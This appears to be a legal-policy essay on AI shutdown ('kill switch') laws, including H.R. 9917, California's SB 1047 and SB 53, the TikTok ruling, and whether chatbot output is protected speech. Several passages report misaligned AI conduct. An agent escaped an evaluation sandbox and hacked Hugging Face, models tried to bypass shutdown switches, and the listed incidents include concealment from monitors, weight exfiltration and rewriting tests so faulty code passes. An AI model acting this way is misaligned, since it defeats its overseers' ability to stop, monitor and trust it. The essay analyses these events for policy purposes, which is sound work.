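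TikTok, a platform for short videos, had more than 170 million American users when Congress passed a law against it in 2024. Its parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China, and Chinese law requires it to cooperate with the country's intelligence services. President Trump had tried to restrict the platform by executive order in 2020, but courts blocked the restrictions because they exceeded his statutory powers. Officials in the next administration negotiated with ByteDance for two years without reaching an agreement that satisfied them.

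The 2024 law named TikTok and gave it 270 days to separate its American business from Chinese control. If it missed the deadline, other companies could not legally distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States. The government could act against the companies TikTok depended on, so it didn't need TikTok to have an off switch. The same method could work against an AI developer that rents its processors.

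TikTok and a group of its users argued that no sale was possible in 270 days and that the law was therefore a ban. The D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny applied but still upheld the law. The U.S. Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and upheld the law unanimously a week later, two days before the deadline. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that the First Amendment applied, because TikTok selects and arranges videos and the law barred others from distributing the result.

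The government's main reason for the law was the data TikTok could collect, including users' locations, private messages, viewing habits and typing rhythms. If a user shared her contact list, the app could also collect the names and photographs of people who had never joined. The government feared that China would use this information to track federal employees, blackmail people and spy on companies. The justices considered this reason content-neutral because it did not depend on what anyone posted, and TikTok could not have escaped the law by changing its videos.

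TikTok objected that China was unlikely to demand the data and had better ways of getting it. The Court relied on the must-carry rulings about cable television to answer that Congress may act on reasonable predictions. It noted that China had spent years assembling data on Americans, and said it did not matter that nobody had shown China using TikTok to do this. The Court also rejected the complaint that other apps collect similar data, because Congress may deal with one part of a problem at a time. It described the law as a conditional ban that would end if TikTok changed owners, and refused to strike it down just because milder measures might have worked.

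This reasoning would help defend an AI shutdown law much as the must-carry rulings would, but the Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding and said that a law targeting any other speaker would need separate analysis. It relied on TikTok's scale, the sensitivity of its data and China's ability to control the platform. An American developer whose model behaves dangerously may have similar scale but is not controlled by a foreign government, so the government would need different evidence to justify singling it out.

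The government's second reason for the law was that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok, which comes much closer to regulating content. The Court also avoided deciding whether this reason was content-based, because the justices were satisfied that Congress would have passed the law for data security alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that they had not endorsed it. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. He seriously doubted that the law was content-neutral, but voted to uphold it because he found the data threat compelling and the years of failed negotiation persuasive. A government that ordered a chatbot closed for misleading voters would be relying on the kind of reason that the Court did not rule on.

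After the ruling TikTok went dark in the United States but soon came back, as Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) describes.

### Who decides, and when a judge looks

| Power or case | Trigger | Who decides | Court review | Effect on uninvolved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 606 | War or, for radio, another national emergency | The President | None required before closure | A whole network could close |
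| SOP 303 | A danger such as a radio-triggered bomb | State or federal security officials | None in the procedure | Everyone in the area loses mobile service |
| BART | An expected protest | The transit agency | None before the shut-off | Passengers in four stations lost service |
| *Arcara* | Prostitution on the premises | A judge, at a prosecutor's request | Before closure | Customers have to buy their books elsewhere |
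| TikTok | Foreign control and data collection | Congress | Before the deadline | More than 170 million people could lose the platform |

The two closures that reached the Supreme Court left time for a judge to rule first. TikTok had nine months' notice, and the district attorney had to prove his case before the bookshop closed. Officials who fear a bomb cannot wait that long, and neither could officials who believed that an AI model was attacking a power grid. That urgency justifies shutting off a service before a hearing, but the longer the service stays off, the less it justifies going without one.

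The Supreme Court gave uninvolved users more weight in the TikTok case than in *Arcara*. In *Arcara*, Burger discussed the shop's ability to sell books but said little about the people who bought them. In 2025 the justices accepted that closing a platform burdens its users' expression "in a non-trivial way", though this did not change the result. For a widely used AI model, the burden would include lost work and lost access to information as well as lost speech. An order that ended as soon as the developer fixed the fault would reduce that burden.

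## Shutdown duties for AI: California's SB 1047 and the federal AI Kill Switch Act

None of the orders against phone networks, the bookshop or TikTok relied on a law that had required someone to install an off switch in advance. Lawmakers have twice drafted such a law for AI. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The federal AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) reached the House of Representatives in July 2026. SB 1047 would have let developers decide when to use the switch, whereas H.R. 9917 would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

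### SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in February 2024. The bill would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. It defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of the training, any covered model "controlled by a developer", and every derivative that the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies and versions modified with a modest amount of further training.

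SB 1047 covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. If another company retrained a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result counted as a new covered model and that company became its developer.

The words "controlled by a developer" mattered most to companies that publish their model weights, such as Meta. Meta would have had to be able to stop its own training runs and servers, but not the copies that other people had downloaded. Earlier drafts were less clear, and Wiener narrowed the definition after open-source developers complained. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, still warned in *Fortune* that August that people would hesitate to build on downloaded models if they feared losing them to a kill switch, though the final definition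 did not require anyone to be able to delete a downloaded copy.

Open-weight developers had a better objection to the bill's separate requirement to take reasonable care to prevent a model and its derivatives from causing mass casualties or comparable harm. A company that publishes a model can't supervise what strangers do with it, so it might have faced a lawsuit over a version it had never seen. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, criticised the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Jackson reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* that opponents complained of "technically infeasible requirements".

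SB 1047 also covered rented machines. It would have required the owner of a large computing cluster to be able to cut off any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model. The owner could then have stepped in if the developer failed to act.

SB 1047 would have required each developer to write down in advance when it would shut a model down, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. No official could have ordered a shutdown, but the state attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

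Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He thought it could create a false sense of security by covering only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection also applies to H.R. 9917, which also uses a $100 million threshold. Newsom also complained that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", as quoted by R Street, a free-market think tank. This complaint has little force against an off switch, because a developer stops the same servers whether the model is doing a basic task or a high-risk one.

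### The laws that California and New York passed instead

A group of experts whom Newsom asked for advice after the veto recommended protecting whistleblowers in a 2025 report but did not mention a kill switch, as Jackson noted. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers can also submit confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the California Legislature's *CA SB53*.

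SB 53 contains no shutdown duty. The California Legislature reasoned in *California SB 53* (2025) that prompt reports would help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", but the act creates no power to order a shutdown, even when a report is alarming.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, doesn't include a shutdown duty either. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

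### The events behind the federal bill

Two events in the summer of 2026 revived interest in off switches. In June the Commerce Department learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, and made it identify weaknesses in computer systems and demonstrate how to exploit them. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

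In July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then disclosed that the agent ran on OpenAI models, including one not yet released. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an internal evaluation that prompted them to attempt advanced attacks. The agent escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to try to complete its task, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

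Congressman Ted Lieu's office cites both events in support of the bill and calls the use of export law in June awkward. The June episode is good evidence that the government needs a clearer procedure. Officials in effect caused a nationwide shutdown under a law written for a different purpose, and the shutdown went well beyond what they had ordered.

### Which companies H.R. 9917 would cover

The bill defines covered technology as an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines the cost. If cloud prices fall, a future model could be as capable as one covered today and still be below the threshold.

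To be covered, a company must also operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts a company that runs or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The definition depends on who operates a model, although Lieu's office describes this as a duty on developers. A cloud company that sold access to another firm's model could qualify if it earned enough from those sales, but a laboratory that had trained a very powerful model and had not started selling it would not.

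The revenue condition is also ambiguous, because the bill counts revenue from "such technology", which could mean all of a company's covered systems or one particular model. If it means one model, the law would not cover a company's newest and most capable system until the year after that system earned $500 million. Congress could easily prevent that by counting all of a company's AI revenue.

The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would consider factors that include the cost to small businesses, the model's capabilities, and whether a company's work could advance AI for hacking or for chemical, biological or nuclear purposes. The bill would give the agency explicit power to extend the law, whereas the FCC had to rely on an old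 definition to apply CALEA to broadband.

H.R. 9917's duties apply to a covered technology "of such covered entity"; the bill lacks SB 1047's phrase "controlled by a developer". The H.R. 9917 wording probably excludes copies that other people have downloaded, but an agency could try to read it more broadly. A company that both sells a hosted model and publishes its weights would want Congress to clarify whether the duties cover downloaded copies.

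### The four abilities

The bill directs the Secretary to make rules within 90 days requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

1. stop inference;
2. terminate users' access;
3. suspend access for a particular account, user or "use pattern";
4. shut the system down.

The third ability applies when the company or the Secretary identifies a risk of a serious incident, a breach of the law or a breach of the company's terms of service. A use pattern could be a technical sign of hacking, such as thousands of attempts to guess a password. Officials could also define a pattern by subject, such as all questions about a particular protest, which would raise much more serious speech problems.

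H.R. 9917 does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. SB 1047's shutdown duty expressly covered training, which matters because a model can cause harm before anyone offers it to customers. The federal bill also omits SB 1047's word "promptly", so the Secretary would have to decide how fast a developer must be able to act.

The Secretary must also consider requiring a graduated set of responses. A developer might slow the model, give it less computing power or disable one of its capabilities before suspending it. The developer might also move a customer's work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A hospital could then keep its scheduling service running on last year's model while engineers investigated this year's. This is one of the bill's most useful ideas, but the Secretary doesn't have to adopt it. The Secretary must also consider the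 risk that a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The timetable in H.R. 9917 is very short. CALEA gave carriers four years to comply, and they missed the deadline. H.R. 9917 calls for binding rules in 90 days but gives CISA 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies could therefore have to comply before seeing the government's technical advice. The bill doesn't set a compliance date, so the Secretary could reduce the problem by giving companies more time.

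### What counts as an incident

Companies must report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it, and the government can issue a shutdown order only after one. The bill lists four kinds:

1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the system;
2. conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
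3. concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Examples of the fourth kind include a system disobeying instructions where critical infrastructure is involved, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

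Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is especially broad, because AI agents sometimes pursue unintended goals in trivial ways. A programming assistant arguably does this when it rewrites a test so that its faulty code will pass. An order must be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent a shutdown over something so minor. But the company might still have to report it, and thousands of such reports could make the important ones harder to find.

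The first kind covers sabotage by people as well as by the model. An intruder who disabled an off switch, or an employee who ignored a lawful instruction to use it, could therefore trigger the government's emergency power. Theft of model weights by a foreign government is not a listed event, so it could trigger the power only if it led to one.

### Why a risk is not enough

The Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred" before issuing an order. Some descriptions of the bill suggest a lower standard. In a statement published by Lieu's office, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) refers to models that the government "deems too dangerous".

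The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" in the part about graduated responses. The Secretary may require companies to be ready to use those responses when there is evidence of such a risk. The section on emergency orders has no equivalent wording.

If researchers discovered that a popular model would give anyone workable instructions for making a dangerous virus, the Secretary could not order it shut down unless someone had died or the model had hidden the ability or pursued an unintended goal. The June episode presents the same difficulty. Lieu's office says the bill would address models with "insufficient guardrails", but a safeguard that researchers have learned to bypass is not by itself a covered incident.

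The requirement might not restrain the government much in practice, because the third and fourth kinds of incident are so broad. Officials who wanted to stop a model they considered too dangerous could look for a time when it had concealed an action or exceeded its instructions. It would be better for Congress to decide openly whether a serious risk is enough to justify a shutdown and, if so, how much evidence the government needs.

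### An emergency order, step by step

Suppose an AI agent that handles payments for thousands of businesses obtains its own weights without permission and starts a copy of itself on a rented server. This is a loss-of-control scenario, and CISA learns of it before the developer files a report.

The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that an incident has occurred. At noon on Monday the Secretary orders the developer to stop inference. No judge has to approve the order. The developer might object that a proportionate order would have disabled only the agent's ability to make payments.

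As soon as practicable, the developer must preserve the weights and the system's automatic records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has obeyed the order. The bill sets no deadline for the shutdown itself. Government investigators then check compliance by audit, inspection or other means, and the Secretary reports to Congress on the incident and the order.

The developer has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it must keep the model off in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The model could therefore be off for a week before the developer received any answer. The developer also has 60 days from the order to petition the D.C. Circuit, apparently without waiting for the Secretary's decision. Federal appeals courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, but H.R. 9917 sets no special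 timetable for them.

The businesses that have lost their payment service cannot use either procedure, which only the company under the order can use, but a Californian who loses phone service can ask a court to restore it. The bill also sets no expiry date for the order and no procedure for lifting it once the developer has fixed the problem. Emergency measures under the 2010 Senate cybersecurity bill, by contrast, would have lasted 30 days at a time.

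The copy on the rented server is still running, and the order binds the developer, which may have no control over that machine. SB 1047's duty on owners of computing clusters might not have helped either, because it applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, and running such a model takes far less.

If the developer had ignored the order, it could have faced a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, 25 days of penalties would equal the minimum annual revenue needed to meet the revenue condition. Other violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, compared with $10,000 under CALEA. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary must give the company notice and a chance for a hearing, and consider its good faith and any earlier violations. A minor violation doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

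The bill would also require the government to keep companies' nonpublic information secret and would exempt it from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. This would protect the details of shutdown controls from attackers, but it could also keep the public from learning how often those controls fail.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu's office presents the Hugging Face breach as the kind of event that H.R. 9917 addresses. But a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an OpenAI evaluation.

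One could reasonably argue that the breach still counts, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agent had left that environment before it reached Hugging Face. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still in progress.

It is also unclear whether the bill would cover an unreleased model. A company is covered only if it offers "such technology" to third parties. OpenAI would qualify because of the models it already sells. Since the definition of covered technology depends only on computing cost, the law might then apply to any model OpenAI had trained at sufficient cost, released or not. It might instead apply only to systems that customers can use. DW took the narrower view and reported that the bill's mechanism would not stop a product in testing.

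This gap would not be rare. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers test whether models will deceive them or interfere with their controls, and they might test less if every bad result exposed them to a federal order. Congress could protect those tests and still cover escapes by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects computers or people outside the test.

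### What developers can already stop

At least one major developer already has part of what the bill would require, as Anthropic showed in June when it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, which shows that a company may be able to cut off everyone without being able to cut off only some users. A duty to build graduated controls might therefore change more than a duty to build a complete shutdown.

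Anthropic has cut off every user, so other leading developers would find it hard to argue that doing so is technically impossible. The episode is weaker evidence about how fast a developer can act, because suspending customers' access after an export order differs from stopping an agent in the middle of an attack.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it was strengthening protections around its future training and evaluations, according to Roll Call. Better protections can make an escape less likely, but a developer also needs a way to stop a model that has escaped.

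Federal law does not require developers to maintain any of these controls. Several large companies have agreed to show new models to the American government before release, but the agreement does not require a kill switch, according to DW. Inspection before release is not a substitute for one, because officials can miss a fault that appears later. A legal duty would stop a company from abandoning its shutdown controls when money was short, and it would also apply to competitors that had never built any.

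### Support and criticism

When Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, supported it on the grounds that no current law guarantees a working off switch. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared the duty to brakes, which let people drive faster, and predicted that developers with good controls would win customers. If he is right, many developers will install those controls without a law, so his argument supports off switches better than it supports requiring them. Steinhauser's argument is stronger because it concerns the developers that won't install them voluntarily.

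Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll suggests that the duty to build this capability is popular, but it is weaker evidence of support for the emergency power, the more controversial half of the bill.

Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, says the bill lets the government shut AI down "on a whim". This is an exaggeration, since an order requires an incident, consultation with two other officials and a proportionate response. But the fear has some basis, because the bill defines loss of control loosely, does not involve a judge and sets no end date. A government that disliked a developer could easily find an unintended goal in the behaviour of that developer's models.

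The switch also might not work. DW notes that the government would still depend on private companies to cooperate, and that future models might bypass a switch, as some have already tried to do in controlled tests. CALEA has the first problem too, since police rely on a carrier's employees to activate a tap. Large daily penalties and inspections are a reasonable answer to a company that refuses to cooperate, but they can't help a company that has lost control of its own system.

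American models also have users around the world. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to POLITICO. Foreign governments had become wary after the White House abruptly restricted new models. An order under H.R. 9917 could cut off foreign hospitals and banks along with American ones, and the bill gives foreign governments no say in it. Clear rules might reassure other countries more than improvised export controls did, but a permanent shutdown power could encourage them to buy their AI elsewhere.

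### California tries again

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new AI safety rules, including a way to require the kill switch he vetoed two years earlier. Kuang (2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*) attributes the reversal to growing public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other companies. The order itself did not require a shutoff (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

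The recommendations came out two months later. Developers of large systems would have to show they could shut their models down in an emergency, and state officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The panel also wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

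The demonstration requirement would fix a weakness in H.R. 9917, which provides for an audit only after an order, so the government might discover during an emergency that a developer's off switch had never worked. California's approach also gives the developer the first chance to act, which would make orders rarer.

The panel's proposals are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators to enact "real shutdown authority". Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. In the same week as the panel's report, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

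### Where the federal bill stands

At the end of November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the newly elected Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Otherwise the bill will lapse and he will have to introduce it again. He will then be in a better position, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the House, and he expects them to control the chamber.

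*Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Lieu also plans to release a wider bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. The bill would set national standards that states could strengthen. Lieu told the industry that it no longer had a choice and was "gonna get regulated."

The FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A developer could argue that California's demonstration requirement is a kind of audit, though a shutdown duty does not clearly fall into any of those categories. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan has since published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, but no bill text had followed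 by late November.

Apart from its secrecy clause, H.R. 9917 does not displace state law. If both the federal bill and the California proposals passed, a developer in San Francisco could receive shutdown orders from two governments. Legislators would need to decide what happens if one government orders a model shut down and the other wants a hospital's copy kept running.

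## What the cases share, where they differ, and how far they reach AI

H.R. 9917 would combine two powers that the older cases kept separate: making companies build a capability and shutting down a service. CALEA makes companies build a wiretapping capability, but customers can keep talking while police use it. BART's shut-off and the TikTok law could cut off people's communication, but neither relied on a duty to install an off switch first.

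| Case | What must be built | Who may trigger it | Court approval | Effect on speech | Ground of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA | Wiretap access in carriers' networks | Police with lawful authority, through a carrier's employee | Normally before | Calls continue, though people may speak less freely | The statute's wording and the FCC's reasoning |
| Must-carry | Nothing new, but cable systems must reserve channels | A local station that claims a place | None needed; courts reviewed the law itself | Operators lose control of some channels | First Amendment; upheld under intermediate scrutiny |
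| BART shut-off | Nothing; BART owned the equipment | The transit agency | None before | Passengers in four stations lost mobile service | No court ruling on speech |
| TikTok law | Nothing; the owner must sell or close | Congress, by setting a deadline | None needed; courts reviewed the law before the deadline | More than 170 million people could lose the platform | First Amendment, assumed to apply; upheld under intermediate scrutiny |
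| H.R. 9917 | Ability to stop inference, end access, suspend accounts and shut down | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after a covered incident | After only | The duty stops no output; an order could stop all of it | Not yet law |

Only must-carry and the TikTok law produced rulings on freedom of speech. In both cases, the courts reviewed a choice Congress had made after years of hearings or negotiation. Under H.R. 9917, Congress would choose the capability, but a single official would decide when to use it, perhaps within hours. A court could defer to Congress on the duty to build the capability and still closely examine an order to use it.

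### Is running a model speech?

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. The company asked Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, to dismiss the case, comparing its chatbots to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* reports that Conway agreed the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that early stage to hold that the output was protected speech. Most of the claims went ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, and the parties later settled before she had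 to decide the question.

In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) traces Conway's doubts to a question from Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case on the Florida and Texas social media laws. Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought a chatbot's replies might also lack such a choice.

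Other rulings are mixed. A Georgia state judge's 2025 decision in *Walters v. OpenAI* "seemed to suggest" that the First Amendment protects chatbot outputs, according to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose ruled on a California law that bars companies from giving minors addictive social media feeds. EPIC (2026), which supported the state, welcomed the order as rejecting the claim that such features are protected speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacked the order for protecting a company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. If courts applied that distinction to AI, a developer's rules about what its model must refuse would have stronger protection than the model's ordinary answers.

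Barthold, who wrote his paper at the think tank TechFreedom and has since joined the trade group that brought *Moody*, argues that the First Amendment fully protects chatbot outputs. He cites a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The ruling protected the reader's right to receive the material, so he thinks it doesn't matter whether the author is a foreign government or a machine. He also argues that developers make editorial choices when they select training data, set training goals and decide what a model will refuse. In early 2024 Google's Gemini image generator produced Black Nazis and multi-ethnic Founding Fathers. People blamed Google, he says, because they understood that Google controlled the results.

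Barthold considers Barrett's question unworkable. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, and a librarian does not know every opinion on the shelves, but the First Amendment protects both paintings and libraries. He thinks it is enough that people made some choice in the process and that the result is expressive.

His argument is persuasive against laws that tell a chatbot what to say, his main target, but much weaker against a requirement to build an off switch. He accepts that a state can regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, and a duty to be able to stop a model that breaks into computers looks a lot like a cybersecurity rule. In March 2026, before the summer's break-ins by AI agents, he dismissed in a footnote the danger of a superhuman AI that wants to harm people as too speculative to plan for.

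Users' rights matter more once an official orders a shutdown, because users then lose information they may have a right to receive. Barthold cites a 1959 case about a Los Angeles bookseller, in which the Supreme Court reasoned that a burden on the seller would become a burden on the reading public.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect the algorithms for training and inference as speech, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with one another. They don't expect courts to protect model weights, which nobody reads and which resemble the object code that an appeals court declined to protect in *Bernstein*. In their view, the model itself has no speech rights, and its outputs are the speech of the person using it, who means to convey something even if the model distorts it.

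The division between unprotected weights and protected answers helps the government only a little. A model produces its answers by running its weights, so officials cannot shut down the weights without also stopping the answers. The government could still describe the loss of those answers as an incidental burden. The division is also hard to apply to an agent that works for hours on one vague instruction, since little of what it writes expresses anything its user had in mind.

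Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, considers the protection weak. His paper, written for the America First Policy Institute and mainly about child safety, describes a chatbot as an interactive service that responds to one person at a time, unlike a social network, where people debate their neighbours. He thinks chatbots resemble the feeds that the *Moody* majority set aside, whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online". But the Court was describing feeds that apply no content standards of their own. Most commercial chatbots apply such standards, because their developers train them to refuse certain requests.

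Thayer also reads the TikTok ruling as showing that a law may avoid First Amendment review if its main justification is unrelated to content. That overstates the ruling, because the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and then tested the law under intermediate scrutiny.

These writers disagree less about shutdown duties than about chatbots in general. Thayer expects intermediate scrutiny for a rule that covers all chatbots regardless of content, and Mark and Scher expect it for content-neutral safety rules. Barthold's argument for strict scrutiny depends on a law treating some views, topics or speakers worse than others. A court reviewing a neutral shutdown duty could therefore leave the question open, as the Supreme Court did with TikTok.

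AI agents make the question harder. At a September panel on Capitol Hill (transcribed in NetCaucus 2026), Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology asked how the First Amendment applies when an agent buys the wrong airline tickets. Barthold, another panelist, agreed that agents complicate matters. Megan Iorio of EPIC thought that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it is not, and that the hard part would be telling the two apart. An agent buys a ticket by sending text to an airline's computer, but a thief who empties a bank account online also sends text. A court that treated all such messages as protected speech would have trouble explaining why fraud is illegal.

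### Carrier or publisher?

An AI developer is not quite a carrier, which transmits whatever its customers say, or a publisher, which chooses what to print. It does not write or approve individual answers, but by training the model that composes them, it influences their tone, their opinions and the subjects they avoid.

The cable operators in the must-carry case are a closer comparison. The Supreme Court treated them as speakers and still upheld the must-carry law, so calling an AI developer a speaker would not by itself invalidate a shutdown duty.

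Whether an AI business is more like a carrier or a publisher probably depends on the product. A companion chatbot with a carefully designed personality is close to a published work. A developer that sells access to a model and lets business customers write most of the model's instructions is closer to a carrier. The owner of a data centre that rents out processors is closer still, because it does not choose which model runs on them. An agent that pays invoices is more like a bookkeeper than a carrier or a publisher.

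Calling developers carriers might not help the government. If a model is only a tool or a channel, its users are the speakers, and an order stopping it silences them much as BART's shut-off silenced passengers. Developers also take a risk by calling themselves publishers, because a company that claims a chatbot's answers as its own expression will find it harder to disclaim responsibility when a family sues over what the chatbot told their child.

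### What CALEA's survival is worth

CALEA has gone three decades without a speech challenge, but how much that should reassure Congress depends largely on whether AI developers are carriers. In 1994 a telephone company had no recognised speech interest in how its switches worked, so the lack of a challenge from such companies is little evidence of how a court would treat a developer that can claim to make editorial choices.

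AI companies have also been quick to raise the First Amendment. In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI "nudification" tools, which make fake sexual images of real people, by a combined legislative vote of 197 to 1. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban was to take effect. On 4 September a federal judge, Donovan Frank, refused to block the law. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment. He ruled against xAI because it had not shown that it would suffer immediate and irreparable harm. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the company would have acted sooner if it had really feared such harm.

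A federal appeals court also paused the ban at one point, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Neither a refused injunction nor a temporary pause settles whether the law is constitutional. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a lawsuit by a woman who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the defence does not protect the company's conduct.

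A shutdown law would therefore probably face a speech challenge within weeks. When a court asks how heavily a duty to build burdens speech, the government could answer that telephone companies have carried their customers' calls under CALEA's build duty since the 1990s. But CALEA would not help the government defend an order to stop a model, because nothing in CALEA lets officials cut off a call.

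### Duties on the companies that own the computers

Congress might also put duties on the companies that own the computers used to train AI, as SB 1047 would have done in California. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a student article in a Harvard law journal, examines the related idea of making those companies watch for dangerous AI projects. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data and offer confidential computing, which processes data in sealed-off hardware that the machine's owner cannot look into. To find out what a customer is training, a provider might have to build a way around its own protections.

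Lu argues that forcing a provider to build that access would be compelled speech, because encryption software reflects the provider's public promises about privacy and the law would make the company contradict itself. Lu would apply strict scrutiny and expects the law to fail that test. It would open up every customer's data to find the few who are building dangerous models, and they could avoid detection by adding their own encryption or splitting the work into smaller projects.

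Lu considers some other duties much safer. A provider could probably be made to report who bought computing power, how much and when, because these are plain facts it already records. A duty to report whether a customer's model could be used for cyberattacks would be harder to defend, because it requires a judgement the provider may be unable to make with any confidence.

Lu's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that code is expressive to the conclusion that strict scrutiny applies. In *Junger*, which Lu relies on, the court chose intermediate scrutiny. After Lu's article, the Third Circuit's ruling on gun files made protection for code harder to claim.

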